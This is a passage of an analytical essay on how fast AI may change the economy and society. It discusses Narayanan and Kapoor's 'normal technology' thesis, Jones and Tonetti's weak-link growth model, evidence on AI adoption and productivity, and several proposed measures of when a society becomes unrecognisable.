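The main reason people give for expecting AI to change society gradually is that even a machine that can do a whole job changes little until firms, hospitals and courts reorganise their work around it. In the past, that has usually taken decades. Some economists add that output depends on many tasks at once, so the slow ones would hold back the rest even if every organisation adopted AI tomorrow. Neither argument requires AI to stop improving.

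### Invention, products and adoption

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people should treat AI like electricity and other powerful general-purpose technologies. They divide a technology's progress into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, building the next large language model is invention, using it in a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting most law firms to rely on that tool is diffusion.

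Several things slow each stage, and Narayanan lists some of them in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Researchers tend to crowd onto the same few ideas. A capable model may not be reliable enough to sell, and a good test score may not predict how well it does a job. AI can pass the bar exam, for example, but a lawyer's work is different from answering exam questions. Some products also improve only through use. Self-driving cars need experience on real roads, but companies can deploy many of them only once they are safe, so the experience accumulates slowly.

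Diffusion is the slowest stage because much of it is outside any one user's control. People can learn a new tool in months, but changes to law, professional rules and the structure of organisations need many people to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the harm caused by the delay. They add that AI often speeds up the parts of a job that earlier software had already made quick, while the bottleneck is a regulation or another outside constraint. Competition can also cancel the gain in law and scientific research. For example, neither side in a lawsuit is better off if both can write twice as many documents.

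### How factories took to electricity

Narayanan's historical model is the electrification of factories. A typical factory of the 1880s had one large steam engine, which turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried the power from the shaft down to each machine. Machines therefore stood in rows beneath the shaft, and buildings had several storeys to keep the shafts short. When owners first bought electric motors, many put one where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but not much else.

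The large gains from electricity came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put the whole factory on one floor and stop one section without stopping the rest. But this required new buildings, new methods of supervision and workers with different training, and few owners would demolish a sound factory to make the change. Electric motors supplied about a twentieth of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and a little over half in 1920. Productivity in manufacturing surged only in the 1920s, some 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York.

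The example shows that a better technology can be on sale for decades before most of its benefits arrive, but AI may not follow the same course. When electric motors replaced engines, people still had to work out how to reorganise the factory. An AI system that could do everything a clerk does might fit into an existing office as a new clerk would, and might also help reorganise it. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that the office must still satisfy courts, regulators and customers. This is a good reply for medicine or aviation, but it is weaker for trades with few rules, where a new firm can use AI from its first day.

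### What Narayanan and Kapoor expect

Narayanan and Kapoor still expect AI to be a major technology. Narayanan expects its transformative effects to unfold "over decades", and he thinks most human work will eventually consist of specifying what AI should do and keeping control of it. He compares this to the industrial revolution, which he calls a near-total redefinition of work. In the guide, he and Kapoor say that their view could be mistaken for scepticism only in Silicon Valley, and that their expectations for AI's effect on labour are at the more aggressive end of the range among economists. They also expect many social effects to surprise everyone, as the popularity of AI companions already has.

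They don't predict what comes after the world they describe, writing, "We do not know." They argue that someone at the start of the industrial revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial society but could not have foreseen electricity or computers. When people who expect superintelligence soon ask about 2027, they answer that it will look much like 2025, but they offer no scenario for 2035 or 2045 because they think the outcome depends heavily on political choices that nobody has made yet.

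This makes their position harder to test than a forecast with dates, but the position still implies that a sudden jump in what AI can do will not lead to an equally sudden jump in its effects. They expect slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly, so they object when people adopt their view after a disappointing model release.

They apply this even to AI that improves itself. They argue that most limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by redesigning itself. In 2025 they also thought that researchers were nowhere near building self-improving AI. But in a footnote to the guide, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement. This concession matters more now because Binder reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code.

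### Why scarce tasks hold back output

Adoption might be slow for reasons that are hard to put into an equation. The economists' argument about weak links is easier to state mathematically, and Jones and Tonetti (2026) develop it most fully in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

Suppose that an economy's output Y depends on many tasks, and that Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts done of each. A standard way to combine them is

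Y^r = a₁Y₁^r + a₂Y₂^r + …  with r = (σ − 1)/σ

The numbers a₁, a₂ and so on give the importance of each task. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, then r is negative, and a negative power of a very large number is close to zero. So when machines do an almost unlimited amount of one task, its term on the right approaches zero, and the remaining terms keep output finite.

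In a competitive economy, each term's share of the right-hand side equals that task's share of total costs. Now suppose that tasks with a combined cost share s become free and unlimited, and nothing else changes. Their terms vanish, leaving a fraction 1 − s of the original sum:

(new Y)^r = (1 − s) × (old Y)^r

Raising both sides to the power 1/r gives the gain in output:

new Y / old Y = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

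With σ = 0.5, the exponent is −1 and the gain is 1/(1 − s). The tasks then behave like the legs of a journey. If someone spends five hours on a plane and five hours getting to and from airports, a faster plane could at most halve the journey time, even if the flight took no time.

The table shows the factor by which output rises.

| Tasks made free | Share of costs | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
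|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work | one-third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of all tasks | 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| Nineteen tasks in twenty | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value for the elasticity of substitution between tasks. On that assumption, unlimited free cognitive work would make the country less than a fifth richer, and even automating 95% of tasks would raise output less than fourfold. With an elasticity of 0.75, the same automation would raise output 8,000-fold. The forecast therefore depends heavily on a number that nobody can observe directly.

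Jones and Tonetti support a low value with two kinds of evidence. The first is a set of studies estimating how easily capital replaces labour, which give values between 0.3 and 0.7. The figure for individual tasks should be lower, because those estimates also include the flexibility that firms gain by moving tasks from people to machines. The second is spending on computers. The number of transistors on a chip has risen about 50-million-fold since the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen as it became cheaper.

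The second piece of evidence is persuasive for computers as people have used them so far. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person must still decide which matrix to invert. An AI that could make that decision would be doing a different task, and the past price of computing is little evidence of how many such tasks AI could take over.

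### What automation has contributed since 1950

Jones and Tonetti also used their model to measure how much of past growth came from automation. No official statistics record what share of tasks machines did in each decade, so they made their own measurement, which they call "heroic". They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks for each of several industries, then to judge how far machines had taken over each task at different dates.

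On these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

In the model, automating a task does not raise productivity at first, because a firm switches from a worker to a machine just when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine improves much faster than the worker would have. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity in private business grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at the tasks they still did. In the computer industry, the gap was at least 9.5 points.

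They then asked what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. At least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have been lost. Better machines would have made the same tasks cheaper, but the remaining tasks would have limited output. In farming, where machines already did nearly half the tasks in 1950, the loss would have been only about 28%.

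These numbers are fragile. With σ at 0.1, the loss for private business falls to 57%. If ChatGPT overstated the speed of automation by a factor of two, the machines' advantage could be as small as 0.1 points a year, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the growth that would be lost in that case. They marked the version of 29 March 2026 as preliminary. In the January version, they put the loss at essentially all of productivity growth and named the use of ChatGPT as the weakest part of their results. At a talk in February, summarised in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), they attributed around half of all economic growth to automation, though economic growth is a larger total than productivity growth.

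### Growth that speeds up slowly

To project the future, Jones and Tonetti add a loop in which automation speeds up research as well as production, and better ideas lead to more automation. They run the model at two speeds, with machines improving either as fast as they have in private business as a whole or as fast everywhere as they have in the computer industry. For each speed, they consider three possibilities for the last tasks.

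| What happens to the last tasks | At the pace of business as a whole | At the pace of the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines eventually do all of them | Slow acceleration for 75 years, explosive growth much later | Infinite income before 2060 |
| People's share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Slow acceleration, heading for 19% a year in the very distant future | Infinite income before 2060 |
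| People always do 3% | Slow acceleration for 75 years, then a fall towards 0.5% a year | Rapid acceleration, then a fall towards 0.5% a year |

At the slower pace, the three paths are almost identical for 75 years. Growth reaches 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are only 13% richer than they would have been at steady growth, compared with 19% in the January version. In the case where people always do 3% of tasks, capital's share of income eventually falls to zero, because almost everything machines make becomes so cheap that nearly all income goes to the people doing the last scarce work.

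At the faster pace, growth passes 6% in 2030 and approaches 10% in 2040, by which time income is about 2.4 times its old trend. This would be a clear break from business as usual, although Jones and Tonetti present it as a notably slow explosion. But this path starts at 4.2% growth a year, about twice the actual American rate, so its dates hold only if the whole economy immediately starts to behave like the computer industry.

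In slides from May 2026, Jones revises the growth figures upward. The peak on the fast path is now labeled 13%, up from just under 10%, and the slower path shows only slightly faster growth than before.

Whether growth explodes in the model depends on how strongly ideas feed back into output. Jones and Tonetti measure this with a number that is roughly

(people's own improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth rate of output

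Growth explodes if this figure is above 1. For private business, with σ = 0.7, it is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or just under 1, and for computers it is about 2. With σ = 0.5, the figure for private business would be 1.3. A modest error in σ or in ChatGPT's judgements could therefore change the slower path from fast but finite growth to an explosion. Even then, the explosion might be a very long way off.

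### Two ways to a twentyfold gain

The formula gives a twentyfold gain when 95% of tasks become free and σ is 0.5. Binder, who expects an industrial explosion, calculates in the opposite way and also gets a twentyfold gain when people still have to do one task in 20.

The formula assumes that the remaining human tasks keep the same workers and equipment. Output rises because the economy can partly replace what is scarce with what is now plentiful, so each unit of output needs only a twentieth as much human work. Binder's calculation allows no such replacement, and its whole gain comes from moving workers out of the other 19 tasks.

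If both can happen, the gains multiply. Output could rise 400-fold with σ at 0.5 and about 72-fold with σ at 0.3. Erdil and Besiroglu's hundredfold gain is likewise the product of the two, each tenfold. In practice the gains would be smaller, because machines cost money and displaced workers need time to learn new jobs.

So weak links don't necessarily keep the final gain small. In their simulations, Jones and Tonetti also let workers move to the tasks that still need them. Growth is slow in those simulations because machines take so long to reach the last tasks. If people did 19% of tasks in 2023 and machines took 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, people's share would fall to 5% around 2100. At 4.2%, the rate in the computer industry, it would reach 5% around 2055. If output rose twentyfold over the longer period, it would grow about 4% a year, and over the shorter one about 10%. Over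 ten years, it would grow 35% a year, which is explosive. Binder and the economists therefore disagree mostly about how long it will take to automate the last tasks.

Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes the same diagnosis from the optimists' side. The blogger argues that σ matters much less once the weak links are no longer human labour, and expects robots to do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030, which would bring growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that people will probably do for several more decades, such as calming a dementia patient through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten. Bayesian Investor thinks that by about 2030 machines will outperform people at any such task that growth depends on, and that the rest, perhaps including sport or dementia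 care, will not slow growth.

The reply is right that tasks people simply prefer other people to do need not limit steel production. Its weakest point is timing. Bayesian Investor expects robots to improve quickly because AI has quickly mastered longer tasks on computers, and says the remaining problems in robotics are ordinary engineering. But ordinary engineering can take a long time. Jones notes that driverless cars completed a desert race organised by the American military's research agency in 2005, more than 20 years ago.

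Coey criticises the model itself, in its January version. It has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at all tasks together, whereas companies have good reason to aim research at whichever task is holding them back. It doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves AI. Its parameters come from more than 40 years of data, and nothing like present AI existed for most of that time. Coey also suggests adding digital workers as a separate input, which investors could increase as fast as they liked, so that the economy would depend less on a slowly growing human workforce.

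The suggestion about digital workers would change the results most, but only if such workers could do the tasks that are now bottlenecks. Coey admits that proposing extensions is much easier than building a model with them, but some economists have begun to build such models. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a new model of connected innovations in which growth can run to infinity despite bottlenecks, but again only if automation advances fast enough.

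### How far AI has spread

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people can't agree on how fast AI is spreading now. They think this is partly because people confuse deployment with diffusion. A company can deploy a new model by offering it to hundreds of millions of users in a day, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of people in the United States used generative AI at work or in private life in May 2026. Nearly nine in ten of these users used it every week, but only a quarter of them, about 15% of everyone surveyed, used it every day. Surveys of use at work conflict, with two series showing a continued rise towards 50% and another showing a fall.

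Firms have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. Just under 4% said yes in autumn 2023 and nearly 10% in summer 2025. The bureau later broadened the question, so the newer, higher figures are not directly comparable. The percentages count every firm equally, regardless of its size or how much it uses AI.

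Narayanan and Kapoor give several examples of shallow use. In surveys by the American Medical Association, most doctors said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day.

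The last example also counts against them. With GPT-5, OpenAI made ChatGPT switch automatically to a thinking model when a question seemed to need one, and the guide reports that use of thinking models then rose dramatically. What had looked like a slow-changing human habit changed within days once the product improved. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that ChatGPT took two months to reach 100 million users but about another year to reach 200 million, which suggested that the rapid early growth was over. By October 2025, however, OpenAI was reporting 800 million weekly users.

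They do have a good explanation of why adoption feels faster than it is. In the 1990s a family might hear about the internet, wait for computers to get cheaper, try it at a friend's house and finally buy a slow connection that gave access to only a few websites. By then they had some practice. Today each new AI tool reaches everyone at once, so people must keep deciding whether to use it, even if they usually decide against it.

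### What has happened to productivity

People can use a tool often without saving much time, so a tool that seems to be everywhere may hardly affect national statistics. When about 40% of American adults used generative AI, Narayanan estimated that people used it for between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours. If they got 25% more done in those hours, productivity across the economy would rise by between 0.125% and 0.875%, the range he gives. The figure should be higher now because more people use AI and the tools are better.

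Evidence from Denmark fits the lower end. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots seemed likely to affect, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out average effects larger than about 1% on earnings or recorded hours. Their data end before AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves came into general use.

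Software should show larger effects, because programmers adopted AI early and the tools are particularly good at their work. In three randomised trials with nearly 5,000 developers at large companies, Zheyuan Cui, Mert Demirer and colleagues gave some of the developers an AI assistant that suggested code. In the pooled results, developers with the assistant completed about 26% more tasks, measured by the changes they submitted to shared code, though the estimate was imprecise. Each task is only one step in making a product, because someone must still decide what to build, check it, release it and persuade people to use it.

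Hao He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared about 800 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI programming tool, with similar projects that did not. In the first month the adopters added several times as much code as they otherwise would have, but after two months the difference had disappeared. Automatic warnings of possible faults rose by about 30% and the complexity of the code by about 40%, and both stayed higher. The extra code seems to have made later work harder, as one would expect if checking and maintenance limit how fast software can be developed. However, the projects that adopted Cursor were not chosen at random, and the agents of 2026 can also do much of the checking.

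Profits are even further removed from the first use of a tool. The consulting firm McKinsey asked nearly 2,000 people about their organisations in mid-2025. Almost nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of its business, while about four in ten said AI had affected its overall profits at all. These answers were the respondents' own judgements, and competition may have led organisations to pass some of the gains on to customers.

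All this supports the claim that effects arrive well after capabilities, but it gives much less support to the claim that they will take decades, because the early years of a rapid transformation could look the same. A firm halfway through rebuilding itself around AI has paid most of the costs and received few of the benefits. Similarly, an observer of American factories in 1905 would have seen little sign of the changes of the 1920s.

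Radiology shows how hard it is to tell a delay from a permanent limit. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Ten years later there are more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones explains this with weak links. Radiologists do more than read scans, so faster reading makes the rest of their work more valuable. Narayanan isn't sure, as he knows of no ability at which radiologists still outperform AI, and he wonders whether a job is just a bundle of tasks. If Jones is right, radiologists are safe until machines can do the other tasks, but on Narayanan's view they could remain for much longer, because hospitals, patients and courts want a person to be responsible.

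### Slow change without precedent

Jones says that AI's effects can be enormous even if they take 30 years instead of five. He expects AI to change the world "much more" between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

Thirty years is well within a lifetime, so on this point the gradual view is closer to the others than its name suggests. Society could become unrecognisable on the path Narayanan and Kapoor describe if most people's work became supervising machines, and the law, schools and professions changed to match. They would object mainly to the idea that AI must cause this by itself, at a speed nobody can influence. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply by the blogger oliviahelens, treats their scenario as a median forecast, but the guide calls it as much a prescription as a prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to promote useful adoption, train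 workers and strengthen institutions so that people can deal with unexpected shocks. Slower change gives people more time to find a new place, as Polanyi argued about enclosure.

Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up the dangers. Machines have to improve nearly every link in the chain to make an economy much richer, but an attacker needs to break only one. An AI that was superhuman only at software would barely raise national output, by the formula above, but it could help a criminal break into the financial system or a virus laboratory. A disaster could then change ordinary life abruptly, even while the economy was growing at 2% a year.

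## How to measure whether life has become unrecognisable

Jones and Narayanan both expect AI to have enormous effects but think change will be gradual, while Newman might call much the same world unrecognisable. Some of this disagreement is about how fast machines will improve, but much of it persists only because hardly anyone says how different a society has to be to count as unrecognisable.

### A visitor from the past

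The best-known test uses an imaginary time traveller. In *The artificial intelligence revolution*, an essay on the blog Wait But Why, Urban (2015) imagines bringing someone from 1750 to the present. In a talk reported by Knowledge at Wharton, he chose George Washington, in whose time people travelled on foot, by horse or by ship and sent news by letter or cannon. Urban would show him cars, aeroplanes, a space station and recorded music, then a smartphone, and thinks the shock would kill him. Half joking, Urban calls the amount of progress needed for a fatal shock a "Die Progress Unit".

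If George Washington brought Leonardo da Vinci from 1500 to 1750, Tim Urban thinks Leonardo would survive the shock. For the shock to be fatal, Washington would need to bring a hunter-gatherer from before farming, who had never seen a crowd, let alone a city or an ocean-going ship. *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* treats this fatal amount of change as one unit of progress. It estimates that one unit took over 100,000 years among hunter-gatherers, about 12,000 years once farming began, and only a couple of hundred years once industrialisation began.

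This test measures astonishment, mostly at machines, and the result depends on who imagines the traveller. Urban has Leonardo survive the shock of 1750 because Urban is thinking about technology. Someone more interested in belief and government could point out that between 1500 and 1750 the western church split, Newton explained the motions of the planets, newspapers appeared and the English executed a king. A devout Italian of 1500 might have found London's religion in 1750 much stranger than its ships.

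A time traveller can also be confused by a society without being astonished by its technology. In Washington Irving's 1819 story, Rip Van Winkle sleeps through the American Revolution and wakes after twenty years in a village where all the tools are familiar. He declares himself a loyal subject of the king, and the crowd takes him for a spy. Conversely, someone astonished by an aeroplane may learn within weeks how to buy a ticket. People who move from a remote village to a large city face a similar adjustment, and most of them cope, usually with help from relatives. Anyone applying the test therefore has to decide whether to judge by the traveller's first hour or first year. The result also depends on who the traveller is. A woman enslaved by George Washington might notice first that nobody could now own her.

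A blog post called *You Call this Progress* uses the same test to argue nearly the opposite of what Urban does. It compares a person moved from 1885 to 1950 with one moved from 1950 to 2015, in support of the "slightly overstated" claim that no major new invention had arrived in the writer's 45 years. Urban finds that the time needed to produce a fatal shock gets shorter, while the post finds that progress has slowed. Much of the difference comes from the periods they choose. Urban's runs from 1750 to the present, so it includes electric light, the car and antibiotics. Washington might already have died of shock in 1950, so Urban's version can't show whether the years since then added anything.

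### Silver's scale for inventions

Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, from his book *On the Edge*, rates inventions rather than whole societies. As on the earthquake scale, each step up means ten times the effect, and inventions on each step are about ten times rarer than those on the step below. Levels 1 to 5 run from a passing thought in the shower to a product that leads its category. thezvi gives Silver's placings for the higher levels in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*.

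| Level | What it takes | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Disrupts its own field, with some wider effects | Post-it notes, the microwave oven, the video recorder (near 7) |
| 7 | One of the leading inventions of its decade | Credit cards (low), social media (high), the blockchain |
| 8 | A candidate for invention of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | Changes the course of human history | Fire, the wheel, farming, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
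| 10 | Begins a new epoch for the planet | AI taking over humanity's dominant position, or another kind of singularity |

Silver rates technologies by his own judgement, without the instruments that seismologists have. The blogger likes the scale but disputes several of the ratings. He puts the blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, at a low 6 at best, which could mean a tenth of the importance Silver gives it. He thinks credit cards and mobile phones could plausibly be 8s. In his informal polls, electricity easily beat the internet, although Silver puts them on the same level.

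Even his attempt at hard numbers depends on what he chose to compare. He cites an estimate from the chatbot Claude that microwave ovens have saved people $4.5 trillion worth of time, and compares it with the $2 trillion total market value of cryptocurrencies. He is probably right that microwaves have been worth more, but the figures don't establish it, because one values time saved over decades and the other is what investors would pay on one day.

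Under Silver's two rules, inventions at level 7 are ten times as common as those at level 8 and have a tenth of the effect, so a century's 7s should together matter as much as its 8s. A society could therefore become unrecognisable through many middling inventions, none of which anybody would name as the cause. The scale also doesn't measure speed. Fire gets a 9 although it took many thousands of years to change how people lived.

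Silver defines level 10 partly by a singularity, which makes the level hard to apply to change without one. Newman puts his Unrecognizable Age at level 10 and writes in Second Thoughts that the only earlier event to reach it was the rise of *Homo sapiens* to dominance. But if people stayed in charge of the robots in Newman's future, a strict reader of Silver's definition could rate that future a 9.

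### Three levels of transformative AI

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) complained that people who write about "transformative AI" compare it with the industrial revolution without explaining what would count as comparable. They propose judging a change by whether it is practically irreversible, broad and extreme. A change is practically irreversible if no group could undo it, even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. It is broad if it affects many parts of life, and extreme if it is very large for its period. Every level of transformation they define requires practical irreversibility, and the levels differ in how broad and extreme the change is.

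| Level | The change is | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Mainly in one field, such as war or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Broad enough to affect most important parts of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | Also extreme enough to shift the measures of human progress and well-being radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

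Requiring a change to be irreversible excludes less than one might expect. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention the QWERTY keyboard, which is very hard to get rid of but has hardly changed anyone's life. They also assume for convenience that breadth and extremity rise together, which fails for nuclear weapons. Silver ranks nuclear weapons above electricity because they were the first invention that could destroy humanity, while Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone rank them below it because their effects fall mostly on war and diplomacy. Both rankings are defensible, since Silver is judging by what might happen and they are judging by how many parts of life have already changed.

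Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone concede that claims about which technology will reach which level are likely to be "highly subjective and uncertain", and suggest pooling expert opinion. Pooling evens out personal quirks, but it can't settle how many indirect effects the experts should count. For example, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone treat AI surveillance as narrow, but note that it could lead to lasting authoritarian rule, which would affect almost everything.

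Electricity is just as hard to place. It stays on the middle level because it did not shift measures of well-being on its own, as the industrial revolution did. But according to the paper, no single technology clearly has, and radical change seems to come from clusters of technologies. Someone who grouped electricity with piped water, engines and modern medicine could reasonably put the whole cluster on the top level. None of the levels has a time limit, so farming counts as radical no matter how slowly it spread.

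### Why income is not enough

Statisticians publish output per head every year, and using it doesn't require imagining how George Washington would react to an aeroplane, but it omits the biggest improvement that new goods bring. To calculate real output, statisticians take what people spend and remove the effect of rising prices. This works well for bread, but a new good has no earlier price, so the calculation misses the change from unavailable at any price to available in the shops. Even the richest person in 1900 couldn't buy a video call, and when video calls became common they were mostly free, so people spent little on them.

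Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that better price data would not solve the deeper problem. GDP is gross domestic product, the usual measure of a country's output. Leaving aside saving, government and trade, its real growth rate is

g = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + …

where s₁ is the share of spending that goes to the first good, g₁ is the growth in its quantity, and so on. Suppose that people at first consume only food, and its quantity grows at 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the supply of quartets grows at 1%. Once people spend 60% of their money on quartets, growth is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 1%, or 2.6%. In Trammell's example that share keeps rising until growth is close to 1%. People have just as much food as they would have had otherwise, and music as well, but the economy appears to have slowed.

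If the quartets then vanished, people would be in the same position as if the quartets had never existed, yet measured output would be lower. Measured output therefore depends on the order in which things happened as well as on where society ended up. Trammell shows that it doesn't depend on the order only if everyone has the same tastes and spends the same fraction of income on each good, however rich they are. But poor people spend a much larger fraction of their income on food than rich people do.

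The opposite case is an explosion in supply that leaves growth unchanged. Anyone with a browser can now open as many free copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like. The supply of old stories has exploded, but readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. In Trammell's model, this happens to every good in turn. By the time a good becomes free and unlimited, people have moved most of their spending to newer ones, so overall growth never changes.

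American statisticians used to value each year's output at the prices of one fixed year. According to a 1995 article quoted in a comment on the LessWrong post *What do GDP growth curves really mean*, the resulting estimates were "highly sensitive to the arbitrary choice of the base year", and the collapse in computer prices made the problem worse. Statisticians have since moved to chain-weighting, which in effect makes every year a base year. This removed the arbitrary choice, but it also produces the dependence on history that Trammell describes.

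AI is a new test of these methods. In a May 2026 article quoted by Global Advisors, Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey estimate that the American AI sector produced about $250 billion in 2025 and that its output, adjusted for quality, was growing at roughly 2,600% a year. The sector's share of American output was about 0.8%. Multiplying that share by the yearly growth rate gives a contribution of about 21 percentage points to national growth. Using the continuously compounded rate, as Trammell's formula requires, gives less than three. Neither figure measures how much people's daily lives have changed.

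Changes in income don't always match changes in ways of life. Binder's automated economy could double every year while its shops sold the same kinds of goods as in 2017. Russia's output per head was about the same in 2007 as in 1990, after a collapse and a recovery, but in between, the state that people had grown up in disappeared, along with its currency, its guaranteed jobs and most of its rules about property.

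Trammell concedes that GDP growth may be a reasonable proxy for how fast the world seems to be changing, if people's spending on a good is a fair guide to how much attention they give it. But people spend hours a day on their phones at very little cost per hour, so the proxy is weakest for the change that Americans today would probably mention first.

### What an economic singularity would look like in the figures

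Economists have a separate set of tests for whether growth is about to explode. In *Information Technology and the Future of Economic Growth*, Nordhaus (2015) used "singularity" for a point after which improvements in computing and AI make the whole economy accelerate sharply. He worked out which statistics should change before that point and concluded that it was not near. One of the most useful of these statistics is capital's share of income. If machines can do everything people do, and their number grows every year, their owners should receive a growing share of income.

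In an interview for Epoch AI, Trammell compared watching these statistics to forecasting the weather by looking out of the window. If AI improved for years inside computer laboratories before it affected other industries, the figures would move late. He therefore suggests looking at particular goods and tracing the money all the way down the supply chain. A $5 cup of coffee might pay $1 to the café's workers, $1 to its owners and $3 to suppliers, who divide their money between workers, owners and further suppliers in turn. If every firm in the chain split its revenue the same way, owners would end up with

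0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.6² × 0.2 + … = 0.2 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5

or half the price of the coffee. Trammell calls this the network-adjusted capital share. A good with a share of 100% would go on being made if everyone on Earth died. For semiconductors the share has stayed at about half, though the detailed data come out only every five years.

Trammell also works on Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which follows 12 such indicators for the United States. In July 2026 it rated six as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence, and found nothing decisive overall. The two strong ones, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, had both been rising for years. The method compares recent figures with those expected if each trend had gone flat in 2010, so a long, steady rise counts as evidence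 even if nothing new is happening. A "strong" rating also requires a result that would occur by chance one time in 20. With 12 independent indicators, at least one would produce such a result by chance about 46% of the time.

These indicators are good for detecting when production stops depending on workers, but they are a poor guide to whether people still know how to function in their own society. Rip Van Winkle couldn't recognise his village when he woke, yet none of these indicators would have shown anything unusual there. Trammell himself doesn't think it crazy that measured growth could stay modest for a while when the world "is starting to look remarkably different".

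### A procedure that two judges could share

Two judges could agree more often if they settled their differences before seeing any results. Medical researchers do this when they register what a trial will measure before it starts. For an unrecognisable society, the judges would have to agree on five things:

1. whose lives they are judging, for instance everyone in a country or only its city-dwellers
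2. the starting date
3. the length of the window
4. which areas of life to look at
5. how much change counts in each area, and how many areas have to pass

The United States since 1870 is a convenient test case because its records are good. The population measured is everyone in the country. A 50-year window is long enough for a lot to change and short enough that a 20-year-old who knows how everyday life works at the start may still be alive at the end.

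| | 1870 | 1920 | 1970 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 45 | 54 | 71 | 79 |
| Workers in farming | about 50% | 27% | 4% | under 2% |
| Homes with electricity | none | 35% | 99% | nearly all |
| Homes with running water | few | about half | 98% | nearly all |
| New York to San Francisco by the usual fast route | 7 days | 4 days | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Women in paid work or looking for it | 15% | 24% | 43% | 57% |
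| Time on screens each day | none | a few minutes | nearly 2 hours | perhaps 7 hours |

Most of these figures come from the census and from official health and labour statistics, and those for 1870 are rough. The last column uses 2019 figures for life expectancy and women's work because the pandemic distorted both in 2020. The 1920 figure for running water is a guess based on better figures for 1890 and 1940. The screen times for 1970 and 2020 aren't strictly comparable, since the first is mostly television at home and the second includes computers at work.

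Suppose that, to count, a percentage has to move by at least 20 points, life expectancy has to rise by ten years, travel time has to fall to a quarter of what it was, and screen time has to change by an hour and a half a day. A society is then unrecognisable if at least four of the seven rows meet their thresholds.

| Window | Rows that pass | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–1920 | Farming, electricity, running water | 3 |
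| 1920–1970 | Everything except women's work | 6 |
| 1970–2020 | Screens | 1 |

Women's work falls one point short of the threshold in the middle window. It would have passed if only married women were counted, because their rate rose from under one in ten to about four in ten. The scores also depend on the thresholds. With looser thresholds of 15 points, eight years, a third of the travel time and one hour of screens, the three windows score 4, 7 and 2. With stricter thresholds of 30 points, 15 years, a tenth of the travel time and three hours of screens, they score 2, 4 and 1. The years from 1920 to 1970 pass on all three settings, the first window passes only on the loosest, and the years since 1970 pass on none.

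### Inventions that could happen only once

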